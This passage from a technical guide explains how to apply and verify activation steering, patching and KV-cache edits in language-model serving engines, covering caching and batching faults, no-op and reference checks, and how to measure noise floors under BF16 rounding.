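Some methods change the cache directly instead of leaving this to a side effect of the hook. In cache steering, the method that Belitsky and colleagues propose, the model first processes the prompt normally. The program then changes the stored keys and values of one token at each layer *l*:

*Kₗ′ = Kₗ + cᵏSₗᵏ* and *Vₗ′ = Vₗ + cᵛSₗᵛ*

*Sₗᵏ* and *Sₗᵛ* are the average differences in keys and values between two sets of prompts, one whose examples include worked-out reasoning and one whose examples give only answers. The coefficients *cᵏ* and *cᵛ* set the strength. The program applies the change once, before generation, and does not steer any generated token.

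This removes the ambiguity about later passes, but the program still has to edit the right token at the right time. The prefill pass both fills the cache and predicts the first answer token, so editing the cache afterward can't affect that prediction. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The edited token then comes just before the neutral token and can influence everything the model generates. Because the extra token changes the prompt, a fair baseline needs it too.

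Belitsky and colleagues argue that the edit can't build up across layers, because the stored keys and values do not pass through the network again. This is true of the edited token. But generated tokens attend to it, and the keys and values they store can carry some of its influence forward, so the total effect may still grow during a long answer.

A comparison of cache steering with activation steering covered six small models and four benchmarks. With greedy decoding, cache steering scored higher in 19 of the 24 model-benchmark combinations, but the gap was under two percentage points in 16 of them. Gaps of that size are hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary when only the serving configuration changes.

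*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) makes a narrower edit. Its method, V-Steer, multiplies the stored value of a chosen token *t* by a factor *mₜ* and leaves its key alone. In the head's output, the token's contribution becomes

*aₜ(mₜvₜ) = (aₜmₜ)vₜ*

where *aₜ* is the attention weight and *vₜ* the value. Scaling the value therefore has the same effect as scaling the weight, without taking any weight from other tokens. Changing the weights themselves would require the program to intervene at every decode step and use a slower form of attention, while the edited value stays in the cache.

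A prefix-cache hit does not prevent a direct edit to the cache, because the program makes the edit after prefill. But if the edited token lies in a block that other requests are using, the program has to copy the block first, or it will steer those requests too. If the engine evicts the request and rebuilds its cache from the text, the edit is lost unless the program repeats it.

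## Checking that the intervention lands where intended

Most of the faults described so far raise no error and leave the output looking plausible. Seven checks can find them when run on a few prompts before the main experiment, with the same engine, execution mode and batch settings. Several published studies used some of these checks separately, but the order and some of the expected results below are inferred from how engines work.

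The test prompts should differ in length, and some should fill several cache blocks. vLLM's blocks hold 16 tokens by default, according to *Using Span Queries to Optimize for Cache and Attention Locality* (2025), so a ten-token prompt doesn't fill one and can't reveal a prefix-caching fault. Both runs in a comparison should process the same fixed text (teacher forcing).

### Log what the hook wrote

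Each log entry should record the request, the layer, the token's position in the full text, and whether the hook changed the activation. The experimenter lists the intended entries before the run, then checks the log for missing, extra and duplicate ones.

Suppose a hook steers every token at one layer and logs each one, the prompt has 40 tokens, and the model generates 20 more. With a cache, the log should have 59 entries, not 60, because the model never has to process the last token it generates. If the first 32 tokens are missing, the engine probably reused two 16-token cache blocks. Duplicates may mean that the program attached the hook twice, or that the engine evicted the request and recomputed it.

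The log has to record when the hook changes activations, as well as when it runs. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), the patching hook runs on every forward pass but changes activations only when the pass contains more than one token. Without that condition, it would copy prompt activations onto every generated token, but a log of calls would look the same. Pass length is an imperfect sign of prefill. If an engine reuses 48 cached tokens of a 49-token prompt, the remaining prompt token looks like a decode step. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a vision-language model while it assessed earthquake damage, used a separate tracker to distinguish prefill from decoding.

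A hook can also run everywhere and write nothing. A user reported in the Hugging Face forum thread *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results* that steering changed none of the yes-or-no answers about a set of images. The posted code adds its correction only if it finds the attention keys and the image receives less attention than a set threshold. A reply noted that the code also assumes the image always occupies the same token positions. The thread does not establish which problem caused the result, but a log of writes would have narrowed down the possibilities.

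Token numbers refer to the same tokens in two runs only if the token sequences match. A contributor to *KV Graft Steering*, another Hugging Face thread, found that a prompt had 60 tokens when encoded whole and 62 when encoded in two pieces. In one analysis in *RouteVerify* (2026), a patching study of mixture-of-experts models, the date in the prompt header made the token sequences for two gpt-oss models differ in all 580 cases. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, stopped data collection if the programs for generating text and measuring activations encoded a prompt differently. Comparing token sequences takes almost no effort and should come before any other comparison.

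Replaying a CUDA graph does not run Python code, so it skips any Python log statements. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for verifying a model's computation, avoids this by recording values with an operation inside the graph. It also reconstructs the activations that a prefix-cache hit skips. Logs used to check an intervention need to label these reconstructed activations, because they are not evidence that a hook ran on those tokens. The system's simpler reference recorder, which copied data to the computer's main memory at every step, cut decoding speed by 53% to 85%, so detailed logging is practical only for small tests.

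A correct log shows where the hook wrote, but not whether it wrote the right values. It also can't rule out a contaminated baseline, because an unsteered request has an empty log even if it reads cached keys and values from a steered one.

### Measure the change in the activation

The next step is to save the activation just before and after the intervention and subtract, in FP32:

*Δ = h′ − h*

For steering, *Δ* should equal *αv* apart from rounding. The allowed error depends on the size of each activation component. If the hook rounds only once, to BF16, the error can reach 1 for a component between 256 and 512, but only about 0.004 for one between 1 and 2. A single tolerance for the whole vector would be too strict for some components and too loose for others.

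Projecting the change onto the steering vector gives the coefficient that the model actually received:

*α_measured = (Δ · v) / (v · v)*

If the intended coefficient is 4, a measured value of 8 suggests that the program attached the hook twice. A value of 16 on four GPUs suggests that each GPU added the vector before the GPUs summed their results.

This calculation also reveals scaling errors. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the steering vectors at three layers had lengths of 33 to 59, while the residual stream had an average length of about 244 to 391. The study defined *α* = 1 as one full steering vector, so *α* = 0.5 should change the stream by about 16 to 30. If the code had scaled the vector to the length of the stream instead, the change would have been about seven times as large.

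The "after" value should come from the input to the next layer, not from inside the hook, because a PyTorch forward hook can compute a new tensor without returning it. The values inside the hook then look right, but the model continues with the old ones. Some engines also hold the residual stream as two tensors and add them at the start of the next layer. Adding *αv* to either tensor works, but a patch has to replace their sum.

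For patching, the inserted activation should match the saved one bit for bit after conversion to the model's number format. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes such a check, which includes the rounding that occurs when the program inserts a stored patch.

A steering vector can be added with the correct coefficient and still have little effect. According to a reply in the thread on identical answers, RMSNorm removes most of a change that only lengthens or shortens the residual stream vector. If the steering vector points in almost the same direction as the activation, the following layers therefore receive nearly the same input as they would without steering. Measuring the coefficient also doesn't check position, so the correct vector added at the wrong token still passes.

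### Look for changes where there should be none

In a transformer with causal attention, an intervention can affect only certain layers and positions. Suppose a hook steers token 6 of a nine-token text after layer 10. Compared with an unsteered run of the same text, the activations should look like this:

| Output of | Tokens 1–5 | Token 6 | Tokens 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–9 | Identical | Identical | Identical |
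| Layer 10 | Identical | Changed by *αv* | Identical |
| Layer 11 and above | Identical | Changed | Usually changed |

If both runs have the same configuration and repeat exactly, "identical" means every bit. Other requests in the batch should not change either.

Where the first unexpected change appears helps locate the fault. A change at token 2 could come from padding or a wrong row number. A change that first appears after layer 11 often comes from a mistake in layer numbering. In the Transformers library, the list of hidden states begins with the token embeddings, so entry 10 is the output of `model.layers[9]`. An experimenter who computes a vector from that entry and hooks `model.layers[10]` steers one layer too late. The log would not reveal this if the intended list contains the same mistake.

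Zavattari and colleagues used the same idea to check probes, small classifiers that read information from activations. Their prompts came in pairs that began with the same instruction and continued with different content. The activations at the last token of the instruction had to be bit-identical, so any difference would have revealed a bug.

They also required different prompts to produce different activations at the last position. This exposed a faulty version of OLMo-3 that was missing part of its attention weights and returned the same last-position activations for different prompts. Every "should not change" test would have passed on that model. The table above has the same weakness, so at least one of its "changed" cells must actually show a change.

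Tokens from the prefix cache have no fresh activations to compare, so the experimenter can compare their stored keys and values or repeat the test with an empty cache.

### Run interventions that should do nothing

A no-op intervention runs through the same code as the real one but should leave the output unchanged. The usual choices are a zero steering vector and a self-patch, which replaces an activation with itself. With the same execution mode, batch and cache path, the logits should match those of an unhooked run bit for bit. If they don't, either the intervention code is changing the computation or the runs do not repeat exactly, and comparing two unhooked runs can show which.

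*FearCaut-Qwen* confirmed that its logits were bit-identical at *α* = 0. But at that setting its hook returns the original tensor and skips the addition, so the test shows only that attaching the hook doesn't change the logits and leaves the addition itself untested.

Computing *h* + 0·*v* is a better test because it runs the same operations as real steering. It can reveal that adding an FP32 vector to a BF16 activation produces an FP32 result and changes the later arithmetic. If the vector contains an infinite value, multiplying it by zero gives NaN, which spreads through later calculations. *FearCaut-Qwen* stopped any run that produced such a value.

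Adding a vector and then subtracting it can change the original values. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and subtracting 1 then leaves 255. *KV Graft Steering* points out that setting cached keys to zero does not remove the tokens. A zero key still gets some attention weight, so its value can still affect the output unless the token is masked.

A self-patch tests more of the code than a zero vector because the program has to save, index, convert and insert an activation. *RouteVerify* used self-patches in nine mixture-of-experts models and treated a failure as a reason to discard the corresponding patching results. It warns that passing this test does not mean the patched component has no natural effect on the output.

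A self-patch is exact only if the activation comes from the same configuration as the run being patched. Suppose one component of an activation is 256 at batch size 1 and 258 at batch size 8. Inserting the batch-size-1 activation into the batch-size-8 run changes that component by −2, which can alter every later layer.

Inserting an activation captured at batch size 1 into a batch of eight may not reproduce the original batch-size-1 result, because the activations at other positions and the remaining layers are still computed with the kernels used for the batch of eight. The experimenter should first capture and insert at batch size 8, with the same prompts in the same order, and expect an exact match. If that works and only the version with mixed batch sizes differs, rounding is the likely cause.

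*RouteVerify* found something similar in two Nemotron models, where patches from identical sources gave slightly different results in two runs. It describes this as numerical drift and does not link it to batch size. It subtracted each run's own unpatched result before comparing the runs, and its conclusion still held for both models.

The number format used to save activations can also change their values. Converting BF16 to FP32 and back loses nothing, but FP16 can't hold values above 65,504, so a very large BF16 activation would become infinite if saved in FP16.

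A zero-strength run can also compare two engines, but their results may not match exactly because some difference from rounding is normal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used its *α* = 0 run to measure drift between the model it steered and the serving software that had produced the original answers.

No-op tests often miss interventions applied at the wrong position. Adding zero to the wrong token changes nothing, so the test still passes. A self-patch test fails if the program saves the activation at token 10 and inserts it at token 42, but passes if the same indexing error makes the program both save and insert at token 42.

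### Compare with a slow reference

Some errors can be found only by comparing the output with an independent reference calculation of the intended result. The reference processes one prompt at a time, without caching or batching, and recomputes the whole fixed text. It applies the intervention at positions given in an explicit list, not by a rule such as "the last row".

The list must match the tokens where the team meant to intervene. For last-position steering with a cache, these are all the tokens from the last prompt token onward, not only the newest one.

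If the treatment of each token stays the same after the model first processes it, one pass over the finished text gives the predictions for every step, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. If the treatment changes, as it does when a hook edits only the last position and there is no cache, each prediction needs its own pass.

An even shorter first test for a yes-or-no task, suggested by the thread on identical answers, is to run one uncached prefill pass with the intervention and one without it, then compare the "yes" and "no" logits between the two passes. If neither logit changes across many prompts, the hook probably isn't affecting the model. If the logits change but the answers don't, the intervention is affecting the model, but too weakly or in an unhelpful direction.

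A small gap between the reference and the fast engine is normal. *KV Graft Steering* compared full recomputation with cached decoding by running Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BF16 on the same 60 tokens, without changing any activations. The sampled texts diverged with all four random seeds, starting at generated tokens 135, 19, 26 and 50. Just before each split, both methods had the same most probable token, and no logit differed by more than about 0.19. These figures come from four runs of one model, so they don't establish a general tolerance.

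The same contributor recommends comparing token IDs first, then the logits for the first predicted token, then logits on a fixed text, and finally greedy and sampled text. This order also helps with checking interventions. If the first prediction differs from the reference, the fault is probably in the prompt. If the results differ only after several decode steps, the engine may be handling generated tokens differently than the reference does.

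The unsteered baseline needs to be checked against a reference, just as the steered runs do. Zavattari and colleagues checked whether their evaluation program reproduced the unedited model's earlier behaviour. It did not for OLMo-3, because the program failed to stop at the end of the model's turn. It read "ACTION: d1" as "ACTION: d1user" and marked valid answers wrong, which made every edit look better than it was. After the fix, the rate of unnecessary questions (the behaviour under study) was within 8 percentage points of the earlier rate in all 13 evaluations.

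The reference implementation can share mistakes with the fast code. If both load the same wrong vector or use the same wrong layer number, their outputs will match despite the error. Writing the reference separately, preferably from the method's description rather than the existing code, makes shared mistakes less likely.

### Change the cache state and the order of the arms

The experimenter should then run each arm with an empty cache and with a warm one, and also reverse the order of the arms. Each arm's results should stay the same apart from rounding. If they depend on which arm ran first, requests are probably sharing states they should not share.

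*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that vLLM keeps a finished request's cache blocks available until it needs the space, and removes the least recently used ones first. Waiting for the first arm to finish therefore does not empty the cache, and a cold run requires clearing the engine's cache and any external one. For a warm run, the engine's count of reused tokens confirms that the cache was reused.

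Arms can sometimes share cached blocks safely. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a system in which a base model and an adapter share blocks for text that comes before the adapter becomes active. Similarly, a hook that steers only the end of a prompt leaves the keys and values of earlier tokens unchanged, so they can be reused as long as the earlier blocks were computed without steering.

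This check can't find a fault that occurs with every cache state, such as applying the intervention at the wrong layer. It can also miss contamination if the experimenter compares only the difference between the arms, as the worked example below shows.

### Repeat the comparison in FP32

Repeating both runs in FP32 can help distinguish rounding from a misapplied intervention. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16, so a single rounding error is about 65,000 times smaller. If rounding caused the difference between the runs, that difference should fall by orders of magnitude, though not by exactly the same factor. In Lorup's unsteered models, the difference between two cache paths fell about 3,000-fold. If one run steers 40 tokens and the other steers eight, switching to FP32 will leave the difference almost unchanged.

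For a fair test, the experimenter loads the same BF16 weights in FP32, which doesn't change their values, and uses the same fixed text. The activations, cache, steering vector and logits must also be in FP32, with TF32 turned off. The experimenter then compares the gap between two runs that should agree, such as the engine and the slow reference, rather than the effect of steering.

*Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) compared a robot-control model's actions in FP32 before and after replacing part of the model with a version suitable for CUDA graphs. With identical weights, inputs and noise, the actions differed by at most 0.0000012 across five seeds. The test involved no steering, but a similarly small gap between a hooked engine and its reference would be good evidence that both perform the same calculation.

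Switching to FP32 can hide a caching fault. Each cached token takes twice as much memory, so the engine may evict blocks that it would have reused in BF16. If the fault came from those blocks, the difference disappears and rounding looks like the cause. The number of reused tokens therefore has to be the same in the BF16 and FP32 tests.

Rounding can also make an intervention miss its target. In conditional steering, a tiny rounding difference may push a score across the threshold, so one run adds the vector and the other does not. The two runs would usually agree in FP32, but the BF16 log would still show different interventions.

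### One fault followed through the checks

Suppose a team steers all 40 tokens of a prompt after layer 10, and its cache blocks hold 16 tokens each. The score is the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry" for the first word of the answer. The steered run goes first, and the baseline run then reuses the steered run's first two cache blocks. The scores below are invented, with each steered token contributing equally.

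| Run | Steered arm | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reference | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Shared cache, steered arm first | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared cache, baseline first | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Empty cache before each arm | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |

The intervention log lists all 40 prompt tokens for the steered arm and none for the baseline, as intended. The activation in the steered arm changes by *αv*. Before the steered layer, the two arms have identical activations at tokens 33 to 40. The baseline has no recorded activations for tokens 1 to 32, which may indicate a problem, but a program that compares only the available rows would report no error.

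The team then runs a no-op with *α* = 0. This run reuses the same steered blocks as the baseline and also scores 2.0, so the two match bit for bit even though both are wrong.

The slow reference agrees with the engine on the steered arm but gives −2.0 for the baseline, where the engine gives 2.0. Reversing the order confirms that the cache is responsible, because the engine's baseline returns to −2.0 and its steered arm falls to −1.0. A team that looked only at the difference would have seen 1.0 in both orders and might have concluded that the order didn't matter.

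The baseline is still about 4 points from its reference in FP32, so rounding doesn't explain the gap. The team should give each arm its own cache salt, then repeat the comparison with the reference and run the arms in both orders, because an external cache might ignore the salts.

### Symptoms and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered logits are bit-identical | The hook did not write, or a CUDA graph skipped it | Compare the next layer's input with and without the hook |
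| The start of the prompt is missing from the log | The engine reused a cached prefix | Turn off prefix caching and repeat |
| The measured coefficient is a multiple of *α* | Duplicate hooks, or several GPUs each adding the vector | Use one hook on one GPU |
| Earlier tokens change | A wrong row, padding or a steered cache | Run one prompt with an empty cache |
| The first prediction matches the reference but later ones drift | The engine treats generated tokens differently, or rounding | List the steered tokens at each step, then repeat in FP32 |
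| One arm's result depends on which arm ran first | The arms share cached states | Empty the cache before each arm |
| A self-patch is exact only at the original batch size | Rounding | Repeat both batch sizes in FP32 |

### Correct patches can still be unnatural

An intervention can pass every check and still put the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that lie within a circle. For example, if the circle has radius 1 and is centred on zero, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural activations, a patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

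Grant and colleagues found shifts away from the natural distribution with three common methods, including patching along the average difference between two groups. Such a shift is harmless if the later computation ignores it, but it can be misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The model may then give the expected answer for a reason unrelated to its usual behaviour. They demonstrated the misleading cases in small artificial examples, so their results do not show how often this happens in large language models.

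Replacing a whole activation with one from another run avoids mixing coordinates, but the new activation may still be unlikely given the surrounding text. Steering with a large coefficient raises a similar concern. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a control that rescales the steering vector to the size of a natural change between two prompts. This makes the size realistic, though the direction may still be unusual.

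*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that score answers), measures how far a patched activation lies from a sample of natural ones, adjusting for how much each direction normally varies. By default, it flags distances above 2. Without further scaling, that threshold would flag nearly every full vector of 4,096 numbers, because even natural activations, if normally distributed, would typically lie about 64 units from the average. An experimenter should therefore first measure natural activations left out of the sample and use their distances to set the threshold.

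The library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. This label is only a warning, since a patch that restores a real mechanism can also have a large effect. Agreement between engines, cache states and number formats does not show that a patch restores a real mechanism, because every setup can correctly compute the same unnatural state.

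## Measuring the noise floor and comparing it with the effect

Even when an intervention reaches the right tokens, its effect can be smaller than the variation the serving software causes. The noise floor is how much the measured quantity changes when only irrelevant serving details, such as batch size, change. If a steering vector raises a benchmark score by two points, but changing the batch size alone can also move the score by two points, the gain is weak evidence that the vector had an effect.

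To measure the noise floor, the experimenter has to keep the intervention fixed while varying the batch size, the request's position in the batch and the cache path. Repeating the run in the same configuration is not enough. In Lorup's study, each cache path gave the same output every time, but switching paths changed most of the continuations. Repeating only one path would therefore have given an apparent noise floor of zero.

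No published study appears to have measured the noise floor for steering or patching and compared it with the effect. Belitsky and colleagues ran steering at batch sizes of 1 and 16, but compared only the speed. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a batch size of 2 and a seed of 0 for its main evaluations, with the same generation settings for steered and unsteered models. Matching the settings avoids an accidental difference in configuration, but results from a single configuration can't show how much they depend on it.

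The closest measurements concern probes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and checked whether a probe's classification of the same text changed. In BF16, changing only the batch size typically changed the activation vector at the last prompt token by about 1% of its length in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and by 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. The models ran without steering or patching, so these figures are only a guide to what such experiments might find.

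### Running both arms in every configuration

In a crossed design, the experimenter runs the baseline and the intervention in every configuration. Let *Y₀(c)* be the average baseline score in configuration *c*, and *Y₁(c)* the average score with the intervention. The effect in that configuration is

*E(c) = Y₁(c) − Y₀(c)*

The overall effect *Ē* is the average of *E(c)* over all configurations. The interaction, *I(c) = E(c) − Ē*, is how far the effect in configuration *c* departs from that average. The standard deviation of *E(c)* across configurations estimates the noise floor of the effect.

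The scores below are invented. Each is the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry", averaged over the same prompts.

| Configuration | Baseline | Steered | Effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1, one prefill | −2.00 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Batch of 8, one prefill | −1.90 | −1.42 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Batch of 1, token by token | −2.06 | −1.52 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| Batch of 8, token by token | −1.96 | −1.48 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
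| Average | −1.98 | −1.48 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Across the four configurations, the standard deviation is 0.067 for the baseline but only 0.028 for the effect, because most of each shift occurs in both arms and cancels in the subtraction. The effect is 0.50, about 18 times this noise floor. If the experimenter had taken the steered arm from one configuration and the baseline from another, the apparent effect could have ranged from 0.38 to 0.64.

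Four configurations give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. If the effects vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.028 is compatible with a true one between about 0.016 and 0.11. Running each configuration twice would also show whether some of the variation comes from differences between identical runs.

The shifts may not cancel this well. In models made by merging the weights of others, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) found that comparisons between conditions survived BF16 rounding because rounding contributed equally to both. But steering changes every later activation, so the two arms may round differently. If their errors are independent and equally large, the effect varies about 1.4 times as much as either arm. The crossed design shows whether the shifts cancel.

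For patching, each configuration needs its own clean, corrupted and patched runs and its own saved activations, and the normalised score replaces *E(c)*.

### Which configurations to include

Batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, the first and last positions in the batch, and three cache paths give 15 configurations, since a batch of one has only one position. Running both arms takes 30 runs per prompt, so a team might use a random subset of its prompts. Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs but can miss a difference that appears only when settings are combined, such as when a large batch also reuses a cached prefix.

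Several moderate batch sizes are probably more useful than one extreme size. Khatri found that activations at batch sizes of 4 and 16 differed about as much as those at 4 and 8, or 8 and 16. The differences behaved like separate draws of random error and did not grow steadily with batch size. However, Cankaya showed that some batch sizes share the same kernels, so the experimenter should check that the baseline logits differ before counting two sizes as separate configurations.

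The vector, coefficient, layers and token positions have to stay the same throughout. Both arms should also have the same neighbouring requests in the same order. Running the baseline through the same hook with a coefficient of zero keeps the execution mode the same too.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured how much steering effects vary with the training examples. They trained each steering method on five random subsets of 24 labelled examples per concept. For each subset, they subtracted the baseline score at coefficient 0 from the score at the chosen coefficient, then took the standard deviation of the five differences. They decoded greedily so that random sampling would not add to the spread. Doing the same calculation across serving configurations instead of training subsets would give the noise floor of a steering effect.

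In their results, a learned method called A-PSR raised Gemma-2-2B-it's score by 0.63 on a quality scale from 0 to 2, with an average standard deviation of 0.12 per concept across training subsets. A simple difference-of-means vector raised it by 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.039. For one concept, that gain is smaller than the usual variation between training subsets, although an average over 50 concepts is more precise.

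Prompting had a standard deviation of exactly 0 because it doesn't use the training examples. Yang and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so prompting could still give different results at different batch sizes.

### Logits, first tokens and generated text

Teacher-forced logits are usually the best starting point for measuring the noise floor, because the text can't differ between configurations. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used this kind of measurement for patching. It copied one layer's activations between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, then measured the change in

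*log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)*

where both answers were fixed texts.

Long answers can accumulate rounding errors even when the text is fixed. If each of 200 tokens has an independent error of about 0.01 in its log-probability, the total error will typically be about 0.14. If all the errors have the same sign, it will be about 2. Dividing by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it shrinks the effect and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same.

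First-token metrics are suitable when the first token carries the answer, such as "yes" or "no", but recording only the top-ranked token hides small changes. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys* (Kanwat, 2026) compared vLLM with the Hugging Face library on 51 multiple-choice questions, using Qwen3-4B with an ordinary cache. Both gave the same answer letter on every question, but the log-probability of a letter differed by as much as 0.33 between them. A patching score calculated from those log-probabilities could have changed noticeably.

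Comparing whole generated texts reveals more differences. On the same 51 questions, 46 of the 128-token greedy outputs matched. Kanwat also ran both programs with compressed caches of Qwen3-14B, each a tenth of the original size. Of 200 outputs, 197 began with the same token and 180 matched completely. The average answer scores were close, at 29.2 in vLLM and 28.7 in Hugging Face.

Claims about how the model behaves when people use it require generated text. Teacher-forced logits can show that steering makes a refusal less likely, but not whether the model would go on to give a useful answer. With generated text, though, the experimenter has to separate the effect of steering from ordinary differences between texts.

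A change in the generated text is weak evidence of a steering effect, because changing the batch size can also change the text. In Khatri's BF16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the token at position 20 in 25%. In FP16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in FP32 no tokens differed. If 30% of texts changed within 20 tokens when a steering vector was added, most or all of those changes might have happened without it.

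When outputs are long, a weak steering vector, a strong one and a new batch size could all appear to change nearly every text. Scoring the behaviour under study, for example by checking whether each answer is a refusal, is therefore more informative than counting changed texts.

Measuring the noise floor on both fixed and generated text helps show where the noise comes from. During generation, the classifications from Khatri's probes changed in only 0.12–0.15% of cases when the tokens matched, compared with 12.9% when they differed. In a steering experiment, a small noise floor on fixed text and a large one on generated text would similarly suggest that most of the variation comes from the model continuing different texts.

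The length of an activation difference is a poor measure of an effect because rounding tends to make the difference longer. Suppose an intervention changes an activation by 3 units and rounding changes it by 4 units in a perpendicular direction. The total change has length 5, though the intervention alone would give 3. Averaging over prompts does not remove this bias, since lengths can't be negative and therefore can't cancel. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, one such measurement fell to 14–23% of its BF16 value when recomputed in FP32.

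The steering study *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared BF16 activations with an FP32 reference on one prompt before its main experiment. In the worst layer, their cosine similarity was 0.9757, which for two vectors of equal length means a difference of about 22% of that length. The study therefore used FP32 throughout. This check measures the effect of the number format on one prompt, so it can't replace a test across batch sizes and cache paths.

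### The smallest change BF16 logits can show

BF16 logits have steps coarse enough to affect the patching score even when the clean and corrupted runs are well separated. The table gives the step for logits of different sizes and how much one step changes the score when the clean and corrupted logit differences are 4 apart.

| Size of the logit | BF16 step | Change in score | FP16 step | Change in score |
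|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 0.016 | 0.0078 | 0.002 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.0156 | 0.004 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.0313 | 0.008 |

Suppose a patch raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.1 and leaves "Rome" unchanged. The true score is 0.1/4 = 0.025, but a single prompt can't produce that score in BF16, because logits between 16 and 32 are rounded to multiples of 0.125. If the logit rises from 19.95 to 20.05, both values round to 20, so the score is 0. If it rises from 20.05 to 20.15, the values round to 20 and 20.125, so the score is 0.031.

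The error can be larger when both logits change. The score's numerator contains four logits, two from the patched run and two from the corrupted run, and rounding can move each by up to 0.0625. In the worst case, the numerator is wrong by 0.25 and the score by 0.0625, before counting any rounding error in the denominator.

Averaging over different prompts can recover effects smaller than one BF16 step. If the logits are spread evenly between BF16 values, a true rise of 0.1 becomes a rise of 0.125 on about 80% of prompts and no rise on the other 20%, so the average is still 0.1. Repeating one prompt in the same configuration does not help, because it gives the same rounded value each time.

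*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports a normalised effect of 0.014 for one single-layer patch, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.023. If the gap were 4 logits, that would be a change of 0.056, less than half the 0.125 step between BF16 values from 16 to 32. An average effect of that size over many prompts can be real, but BF16 logits in that range are too coarse to show it on a single prompt.

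The experimenter can avoid rounding the logits by doing the last step of the calculation in FP32. In most models, the difference between two logits is

*logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = h · (w_Paris − w_Rome)*

where *h* is the final activation after normalisation and the *w* vectors are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. Computing only these two logits in FP32 takes little time. Any rounding in earlier layers remains in *h*, so the crossed design is still necessary.

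A larger gap between the clean and corrupted runs also helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises interpreting the normalised score only when its denominator, which is this gap, is positive and not too small. The experimenter should set the minimum gap before looking at the patched results, since dropping prompts afterwards could bias the average. Reporting the change in logits alongside the score shows whether a large score comes from a large effect or a small denominator.

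### Averages and their intervals

A confidence interval can leave out variation between runs. Kanwat compared two ways of compressing a cache to 5% of its size, using Qwen3-1.7B and 534 questions about 30 articles. One method was 2.4 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to +0.5. When Kanwat repeated the experiment, the difference was −3.6 points, with an interval from −6.8 to −0.6. Readers would usually conclude that there was no clear difference in the first run and a significant one in the second, although only six questions separated the two results.

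Kanwat made these intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws articles at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference. This estimates how much the result depends on the choice of articles, but not how much it varies when the same articles are run again. Yang and colleagues' bootstrap intervals for side effects similarly cover the choice of concepts, but not the training seed or additional uncertainty from generation and judging.

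The variation in Kanwat's results came mainly from fitting the compressed caches on the GPU, because the fitting did not repeat bit for bit. A simpler compressed cache that needed no fitting gave the same answers both times. A learned steering vector could vary in the same way. Using one saved vector in every configuration measures only the noise in applying it, so claims about the whole method also require rebuilding the vector.

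To allow for variation between runs, Kanwat called a difference in accuracy "beyond noise" only if its interval cleared zero by more than 1.1 points, the largest shift between repeats. This margin is uncertain because it is based on so few repeats. Under the rule, both results above are inconclusive. Another comparison, at 10% of the original cache size, passed in the first run, at +4.1 points (interval +1.7 to +6.8), but failed in the repeat, at +3.0 points (interval +0.6 to +5.5).

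A crossed design makes it possible to estimate the sources of variation separately. In a simple model, the variance of the average effect over *n* prompts in one configuration is

*σₚ²/n + σₑ²/n + σ_c²*

Here *σₚ* is the variation in the true effect between prompts, *σₑ* is the serving noise that differs from prompt to prompt, and *σ_c* is the variation in any shift that the configuration applies to all prompts. Using more prompts reduces the first two terms but not the last.

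For example, let *σₚ* = 1, *σₑ* = 0.2 and *σ_c* = 0.03. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.059, mostly because the prompts differ. With 40,000 prompts, it is 0.030, almost all of it from the configuration. Reducing it further would require averaging over more configurations.

Rounding probably contributes more to *σₑ* than to *σ_c*, since it can push different prompts in different directions. Khatri found no overall direction in the changes to probe accuracy, which never exceeded 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons at the last prompt token. A large shift in the same direction across all prompts is therefore a reason to check again for a misapplied intervention.

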